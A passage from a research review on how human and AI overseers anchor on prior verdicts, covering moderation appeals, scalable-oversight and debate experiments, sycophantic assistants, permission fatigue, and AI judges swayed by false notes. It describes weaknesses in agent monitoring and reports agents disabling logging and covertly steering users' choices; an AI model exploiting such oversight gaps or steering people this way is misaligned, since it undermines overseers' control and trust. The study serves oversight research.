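A wrong suggestion did far more harm than wrong arguments, even though Sekwenz and colleagues had given the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals. The most damaging errors were plausible, such as a provision on incitement for a post that was hate speech. Participants who read arguments took longer even when the help was right, with a median of 236 seconds against 204. A moderator with ten seconds per post could hardly use such arguments.

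Participants received no new evidence after the advice, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial with physicians, so the experiment shows automation bias or anchoring rather than lock-in.

A suggestion can also make people more confident. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but they weren't faster. The excerpts could reasonably be read in several ways, so the fact that these workers agreed more with the model doesn't prove that they became less accurate. But their added confidence could make them less open to correction, as confidence did for participants in Rollwage and colleagues' experiment.

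Schroeder and colleagues also found that the model scored better when they graded it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. *Explainability and Hate Speech* notes that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the correct answers, so they could easily inflate their classifiers' scores in the same way. If moderators see the classifier's flag before they decide, their agreement with it partly reflects its influence. A platform that treats this agreement as independent proof of accuracy will trust the classifier too much, and may then train the next version on the same decisions.

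Language models that act as moderators can be swayed in a similar way. *Hate Personified* (2024) tested two models, GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, on posts shown with invented percentages of people who had voted each post hateful or harmless. The models tended to give the votes more weight than the content of the post. Both models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of merely knowing that a machine has flagged a post. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), for example, every participant knew that software had classified every tweet as hateful, and the researchers varied only the explanation. To measure the effect of the flag, they would have needed a group that saw the same tweets without knowing that software had flagged them.

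### Effects of earlier decisions and earlier violations

Moderators judge hundreds of posts in a row, so one decision could influence the next even when the posts come from different people. In a related task, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested whether people form a lasting impression of an AI system from its early performance. Participants corrected emissions data tables that software had filled in. The software's accuracy on the first three tables made no difference to how they handled the next seven. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI changed more correct entries but left fewer errors uncorrected, so they did better overall.

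Sequences can also push people away from their last answer. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites research that found signs of the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a refusal is due after several approvals, among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The paper itself reports that when a language model judges several items in one prompt, its verdict on each item depends on the others. A platform that batches posts to save money could therefore get different verdicts on the same post depending on the other posts in the batch.

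The earlier items in these studies came from unrelated cases, whereas a visible record of one user's violations is partly legitimate evidence about that user's next post. Moderators clearly want this record, and *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) reports that some leave their queue to look it up. But there appears to be no published experiment that randomly varied an account's visible strikes and recorded how moderators then read the same unclear posts, so direct evidence of account-level lock-in is missing. Most of the experimental evidence concerns single, brief decisions, and it supports the claim that a suggestion can influence a judgment much better than the claim that suspicion builds up slowly.

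### What appeals and reversals can show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, analysed the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms had fully or partly reversed 39 per cent of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the outcome.

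These figures show that platforms often reverse their decisions, but they don't measure lock-in. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 100 decisions. On the first, 100 of the original decisions were wrong and reviewers corrected them all. On the second, 500 were wrong, but reviewers trusted the original decisions and corrected only 100. Both platforms report a reversal rate of 10 per cent, although the second left 400 mistakes uncorrected.

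YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent of the decisions in Maynard's data, while the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent. YouTube may have made fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may have deferred more to the original decision. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, so it may have received many hopeless appeals or been too quick to label them that way. SHEIN may remove products carelessly but correct itself readily. The data also leave out everyone who accepted a wrong decision without appealing.

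Independent bodies should be less attached to the platform's first view. According to Maynard, they ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the cases they decided in the same six months. Many of these rulings may have involved no review of the content, so the figure may not be strong evidence that internal reviewers cling to their mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions. In 72 per cent of them, the platform hadn't supplied the content and the user won by default. Users won 88 per cent of cases overall, but when the Centre could see the content, it overturned only 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions.

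Lock-in seems most likely in reviews of account suspensions, but data on these are the scarcest. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. For each case, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. A reviewer who sees only this post is less likely to be swayed by the user's record, but she can't tell whether the earlier strikes were justified.

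Some appeals at Meta may no longer involve a human overseer. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in March 2026 it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. The article also describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta restored them only after The New York Times intervened. Meta attributes that ban to its older tools and says its new ones make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff. Even so, if similar models judge both the ban and the appeal, they may make the same mistake twice. An appeal gives a wrongly banned user a better chance if it brings in new evidence, such as proof that someone else controlled the account. The Oversight Board wants platforms to let users explain their appeals in writing and to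 give priority to human review in borderline cases.

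## Experiments with people who check AI answers

Researchers who study how people check AI answers can use questions with known answers, whereas a moderator may never learn whether a post she removed broke the rules. The researchers can also record how sure each person is before and after seeing the model's output. Much of this work belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

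In many of these experiments, researchers tell an AI adviser which answer to argue for, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance. In practice, institutions mostly use systems that are usually right, and their reviewers know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore let the model give the answer it actually favoured, and told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They argue that hiding the model's answer might not remove its influence, because a reviewer who can guess the answer may be swayed by her guess.

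### Conversations with a model that is right three times in four

In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had already put every question to the model, and gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Half the participants also read an argument by the model for each option before the conversation.

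Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arguments did seem to help where the model was wrong. Participants who had read them were clearly more accurate on those questions, and not noticeably less accurate where the model was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

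The arguments also made people more cautious. A conversation multiplied the odds that participants assigned to the model's answer by about five without the arguments, and by about three with them. Because the model was usually right, the probabilities stated by participants given the arguments were further from the truth overall. The researchers had also predicted that the arguments would help people move more selectively towards the model's right answers, but found no sign of this.

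Participants correctly overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had noticed contradictions in its replies, worked out the right answer from them, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong, or one that can keep a false account consistent.

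### Twenty minutes of online research

The second study gave people more time and independent sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants stated a probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again afterwards, and a third time after searching the web for about 20 minutes without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

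The lists of suggested questions didn't help. People who had them scored 73 per cent, and people who didn't scored 74. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and the research should have made them less confident. This also happened among the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research still had some value, since participants moved further towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones.

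Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Both possible translations began with the same four words, which GPT-4 translated as "At the funeral, I", and its list of research questions included checking that phrase. Someone who confirms that GPT-4 got the phrase right learns nothing about which translation is better, but may feel that its answer has passed a test, which would be reinterpretation. However, the researchers didn't ask participants how they read each source, so some may instead have underweighted contrary evidence.

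Participants may also have found misleading sources. GPT-4 was trained on much the same web they were searching, so a question that misled the model might mislead a careful person too. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73 per cent on average. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study did, but two others scored only 50 and 58. A larger group like this could show whether people do better on the questions GPT-4 got wrong if they never see its answer.

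### Why longer conversations went with wrong answers

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result, that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked longer with the model were less often right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Each extra message was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of being right in the original data and 15 per cent lower odds in the repeat.

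This looks like lock-in, with people talking themselves deeper into a mistake, but Recchia and colleagues have a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the others, 75 per cent of which are right. She scores 80 per cent, better than the model, without evaluating any arguments. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she knows.

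Someone checking an AI's answers would have short conversations when she knew the answer and longer ones when she didn't. Harder questions would also take more discussion, and people get them wrong more often. Long conversations may therefore result from difficulty rather than cause errors. On a reading-comprehension test in the same experiment, length made no difference to accuracy, so long conversations don't seem to be harmful in general. An experimenter could settle the question by randomly limiting some people to two messages and letting others send ten.

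### Telling reasonable deference from lock-in

If a model is right 75 per cent of the time and a reviewer knows nothing else about a question, she should be 75 per cent sure of its answer. She will then accept every wrong answer despite reasoning correctly. How often people accept wrong answers therefore can't show that they are biased. A high score can't show that they are good at checking either, because, as the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, people who follow an accurate system may do well merely by complying with it.

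Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real reviewers with an ideal one who makes the best possible use of the same information. They look at cases where the reviewer's own answer differs from the AI's. Suppose there are 100 such cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 75, so someone who always follows it gets 75 right. Suppose the ideal reviewer follows it in 80 well-chosen cases and gets 85 of the 100 right.

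| Reviewer | Follows the AI | Right answers | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80 times | 85 | None |
| Always defers | 100 times | 75 | Relies on the AI too often |
| Defers at random | 80 times | 65 | Can't tell good advice from bad |

The random reviewer relies on the AI as often as she should, yet does worse than a reviewer who never thinks about the answers. Telling her to be more sceptical wouldn't help, because she needs better information about which answers to doubt. Researchers can calculate these losses only if they know what people would have answered without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice.

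These measures don't detect lock-in, because they describe a single decision. To detect it, researchers need to track how confidence changes as evidence comes in, separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75 per cent sure of each answer and checks it against a source that supports 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If she updates correctly, she becomes 86 per cent sure of an answer the source supports and 50 per cent sure of one it doesn't. Her average confidence rises to 79 per cent for the right answers and falls to 64 per cent for the wrong ones. More generally, a reviewer who starts with accurate probabilities and judges her evidence correctly should not, on average, become surer of the wrong answers.

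The freelancers became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers during their research. This is evidence that something went wrong in the research, and that they were not just placing reasonable trust in a model that is usually right. Misleading sources might still explain the change instead of lock-in, or people might have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and then caught up. A stricter test would end the research by showing each person a decisive source, such as the statute that settles a legal question. Anyone who then abandoned the wrong answer would not have been locked in.

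### Newer models and their explanations

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Its score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and equal weight to cases the reader would have judged correctly and incorrectly without the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time is 90 per cent accurate but scores only 50 per cent.

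Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score worse, mainly because their explanations for wrong answers were more convincing. Most of the readers were small language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. The students correctly judged 84 per cent of maths answers without an explanation and 81 per cent with one.

Showing people the evidence an AI found can mislead them less than showing them its verdict and reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on the sentences the fact-checker was least sure about, on which people working alone were more accurate than it was (69 per cent against 60). Seeing the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate where it was right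 but less accurate where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 per cent where its hidden verdict was right and didn't fall where it was wrong.

As the same pool of people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75 to 83 per cent, and the quotations no longer helped. At that point, showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

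In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
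| An explanation of why it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against clearly moved acceptance of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell the answers apart, but people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60 per cent). With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The result is more persuasive because it agrees with Recchia's first study and with Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts, in which arguments for several provisions did less harm than a single wrong suggestion.

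### Debate and its mixed record

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Each side can answer the other, which a fixed pair of arguments doesn't allow. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared AI debate with a single AI adviser among people who already had strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 60 per cent. Among people with mainstream beliefs, the single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 9 per cent for debate. When these people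 were wrong both before and after the session, the adviser also raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did.

Few of these judges seem to have been locked in. They had nearly the opposite problem, as they were easy to persuade in either direction. They switched in 75 per cent of sessions when the single adviser correctly argued against their answer, and in 51 per cent when it argued falsely against a right answer.

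In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate, and fell from 51 to 49 per cent among those who talked to a single adviser instead. Guessing alone would have raised the debate group's accuracy from 41 to 50 per cent, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The final scores also come from fewer than a hundred people in each group, so the gap between 58 and 49 could be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65 per cent accuracy, but letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

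The single advisers in both studies argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. They are easier to beat than an adviser that chooses its own answer and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

Debate may be most useful to an overseer who can't read a whole file, since each side has a reason to point her to pages she would have missed. In experiments cited by Carro and colleagues, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves, and it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues,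 a one-round debate neither helped nor hurt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate gave overseers their best chance of success at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, though their chances fell in every game as the system grew stronger.

### Asking an assistant to test a suspicion

Suppose the bank's reviewer tells an AI assistant that she suspects the café owner of laundering money, and asks it for relevant transactions. It returns ten evening cash deposits. If a launderer's transactions are 1.5 times as likely as an honest owner's to be cash deposits, ten such deposits drawn at random would justify raising her suspicion from 15 to 91 per cent. But the assistant selected these deposits because they fitted her theory, and it could have found ten in almost any café's account, so they should barely change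 her mind.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically why such help misleads even a person with no confirmation bias. She updates her beliefs as if each example came from the world, but the assistant has drawn it from the examples her hypothesis predicts, so she becomes surer of whichever hypothesis she mentioned. Across many such users, beliefs on average get no closer to the truth, although each person feels she has made progress.

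In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6 first. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, though many people would guess something like "numbers increasing by two". After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another set that followed the rule.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
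|---|---|---|
| Its normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +10 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −21 |
| From a fixed list of random examples | 29.5% | −57 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm people's guesses. People became much less confident when they saw random examples, which shows that they could still change their minds and weren't locked in. They hadn't seen the evidence that would have corrected them. Random examples also worked better than deliberately contrary ones, so an overseer might learn more from an unselected sample of transactions than from an assistant that always disagrees with her. But the task was abstract and had no real stakes, and people had little reason to defend their guesses.

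An overseer who never states her suspicion can still reveal it through her wording or her choice of what to report. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), every model tested judged social situations less well when the user's account was slanted. In one example, a user was suspicious of a colleague's deference, and the model called it "a classic ingratiation tactic". Even hiding the overseer's opinion may not be enough. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims from apparently credible sources swayed models far more often than the user's own beliefs did. If the bank's file contains an alert from a respected monitoring program, the assistant may pick up the suspicion from that alert. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that AI judges of agents' records also shift towards a verdict that someone asserts to them.

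Agreeable advice doesn't always strengthen a first opinion, though. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, from forecasting share prices to dividing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the reverse. Making the AI even more agreeable reduced this convergence but didn't push people further apart.

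They think users expected some flattery and allowed for it, but still learned from the facts and counterarguments the AI mentioned. People's views moved closer together when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The number task offered much less chance of this, because the chatbot mainly supplied examples, and nobody could tell from an example what the chatbot had left out.

The bank reviewer's work is probably more like the number task if she asks only for transactions, and more like the decision tasks if she asks what an honest owner's account would look like. Neither experiment covered a long investigation, in which an assistant may learn the reviewer's suspicion on the first day and then choose what she sees for weeks. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how much people reinforce their own biases by using language models.

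## Reviewing the records of AI agents

The record of an AI agent's work can run to hundreds of steps, whereas an AI's answer to a question may be a paragraph long. The trajectory of the coding agent that switched off a logging tool halfway through a database repair begins with the user's request and the agent's plan. It then shows each command the agent ran, the output and often a sentence or two explaining the step. It ends with the agent's summary. The reviewer may also receive an alert from a monitor, a program that scans runs for suspicious behaviour.

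Few runs reach a human reviewer, and those that do have usually passed through several programs first. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week. After automated filtering and AI summaries, people review about 50 of them. A run selected this way deserves more suspicion than a random one, but if each program relies on the previous one's summary, their agreement adds little evidence.

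The safety benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (2026) includes a template for what a human reviewer receives when automated checks can't settle a case. She sees the agent's task, the relevant policy, the disputed steps, and the state of the system before and after them. She also sees the verdicts of two AI judges, their confidence scores, and the reason they disagreed. Two conflicting verdicts are less likely to mislead her than a single one, but she still sees both before forming her own view. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, human reviewers also started from an AI's verdict, checking its initial classification of failures against each of 144 trajectories.

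### Features of a trajectory that invite lock-in

Reviewers usually read a trajectory from the first step to the last, so their view of the early steps can affect how they read the rest. One participant in a study of agent oversight said that after finding an early error he knew "everything else is not reliable". That conclusion is partly reasonable, because later steps often build on earlier ones. But an agent that misreads a file at step 10 may still have a good reason for switching off a logging tool at step 140. As with the Patriot officers, a reviewer who read the two steps in the other order might explain them differently.

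Throughout the record, the agent explains its own actions. Suppose it wrote that it was disabling the logging tool because logging slowed the repair. Both an honest agent and one with something to hide would write this, so the explanation is close to neutral evidence. Yet a trusting reviewer and a suspicious one could each take it as support for their view.

An agent's account of its work can also be false without any intent to deceive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in a log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

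Anthropic has some evidence that an agent's explanations can mislead a reviewer, though the reviewer was a program. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's automatic reviewer of agent actions, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when engineers also showed it the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The engineers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision.

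If a program writes the summary after reaching a verdict, the summary will probably focus on the steps that led to the flag, much as the bank's AI assistant returned only cash deposits. The reviewer then reads about the disabled logging tool three times, in the alert, the summary and the trajectory, and may count it as more than one piece of evidence.

Some reviewers also have a stake in the run before it starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. A developer who has helped write a plan has already judged it sensible. Like the early answers in Park and colleagues' experiment, that judgement could make her less critical of the result.

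### Repeated approvals in one session

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of the commands if that share were safe and wanted, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

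Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

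The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case repetition explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, even the highest refusal rate, 17 per cent, is low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

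The decline could be lock-in towards "harmless", but fatigue explains it at least as well. A locked-in reviewer reads the dangerous command and finds an innocent explanation for it, while a tired reviewer doesn't read it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry, which is closer to automation bias than to lock-in. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests they can be critical when a request gives them something to think about.

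A careful reviewer may not have enough information either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves any code hidden in the script.

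### Defects that people miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check an agent's work when nothing warns them of a problem. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required automatic checks didn't catch. In one of these, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

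Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and the table shows how far they got. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
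| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through testing and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, so they couldn't have misread or underweighted it. A participant who reran the supplied example of ordinary charges learned nothing about refunds, but may have felt that the code had passed another test. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers may have made the same mistake.

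Five participants, one in seven of those who produced such evidence, had it in front of them and didn't recognise it. They are the most likely to have reinterpreted what they saw, but some may have overlooked a wrong number on the screen or not known the right one. Knowledge clearly mattered, since beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

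Participants could also change their approach. After the first three tasks, they learned how well their solutions had worked, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose better tests and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one where the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds up, an overseer's trust recovers very quickly, which could be dangerous in a long session where failures are rare. It would also mean the trust isn't locked in, because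 one failed check weakened it.

### Plausible plans and step summaries

People often judge an agent by whether its approach makes sense. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Taking part in the planning and execution let people correct faulty plans and mistakes, which improved the results, but it didn't make their trust match how well the agent had done. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that plausible plans misled them. In some tasks, people's changes made the plan worse.

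Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same problem with summaries of finished runs. They asked 12 people to check answers from a web-browsing agent using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap.

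Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is another case of checking the evidence against only one hypothesis. An agent that gets the right answer has usually followed a reasonable process, but so has one that visits the right website and copies the wrong price. A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, unless the reviewer checks how the agent carried out each step.

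The team then built an interface around the list and compared it with a standard display of the agent's steps in a test with 12 other people. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the standard one, at 3.6.

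A likely reason is that the interface put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when that record was wrong. A reviewer could easily mistake the mark for a separate check and so count the agent's claim twice. Participants also tended to verify the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

Agents can also influence decisions through the options they present. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their agent had been covertly told to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agent's influence was smaller than this figure suggests.

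### AI judges that see a false verdict

Because trajectories are long and numerous, developers increasingly have AI models judge them. Some of these judges can run code, query databases and inspect files, so they can check the agent's claims themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown and colleagues tested whether this ability protects the judges from a misleading pre-screening note.

The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They assessed agent runs from five datasets covering web research, work with files, databases, command-line tasks, and software repairs. Each judge first assessed each run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then did the same with a note that attributed the opposite verdict to a domain expert who had already reviewed the run and "determined with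 confidence" whether the agent had met the requirements.

Every judge abandoned some of its correct verdicts on every dataset, and in the worst case one judge abandoned 40 per cent of them. In one example, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run because the expert had supposedly found it incomplete. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

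Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note, using only Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and counted how many extra kinds of fault it reported in failed runs. A note asserting that a fault was present had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. The effect was also stronger when the note sounded more certain, and when it came from an expert rather than another AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

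On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. The exception was the software repairs, where the record often contained tests that the agent's code had passed. A passed test may be harder for a judge to dismiss than weaker signs of failure.

### How the AI judges went wrong

To find out why the judges changed their verdicts, Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each judge's work with and without the note. In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated much as it had before and stated the right conclusion, but then gave the verdict in the note. In the rest, it invented evidence or a requirement, or stopped looking as soon as it found something that agreed with the note. The open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly over these three patterns. Opus 4.7 was one of the three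 models that classified the errors, so it was classifying some of its own mistakes.

The paper's introduction says the judge reinterprets the evidence to reach the suggested verdict. The sorting mostly shows something closer to underweighting, because the Claude judges usually read the evidence correctly but gave the note more weight. Inventing evidence is closer to reinterpretation, but those judges made that error less often.

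Some deference to an expert can be reasonable. If a judge's own work leaves it 95 per cent sure that a run succeeded, or 19 to 1, it should change its verdict only if the expert is more than 19 times as likely to report failure when a run has failed as when it has succeeded. A few experts may be that reliable on hard questions, but the judges had no evidence that this one was. A judge that has counted all 200 rows should need even stronger evidence to change its verdict.

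More investigation didn't reliably help judges resist false verdicts. The Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they took more steps to investigate (a correlation of about +0.2), while the open-weight judges reversed fewer (−0.27 and −0.12). These correlations are modest, and they don't prove that investigating caused the Claude judges' reversals. As with the long conversations in Recchia and colleagues' data, difficult cases may take more work and also leave more room for doubt.

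A note giving the right verdict also corrected Sonnet 4.6 in 30 per cent of the cases it had got wrong without a note, and about a third of those corrections came from better investigation. A false note led the model to the wrong verdict in 18 per cent of the cases it had got right. Whether notes help overall therefore depends on how often they are true and how often the judge would have been wrong without them.

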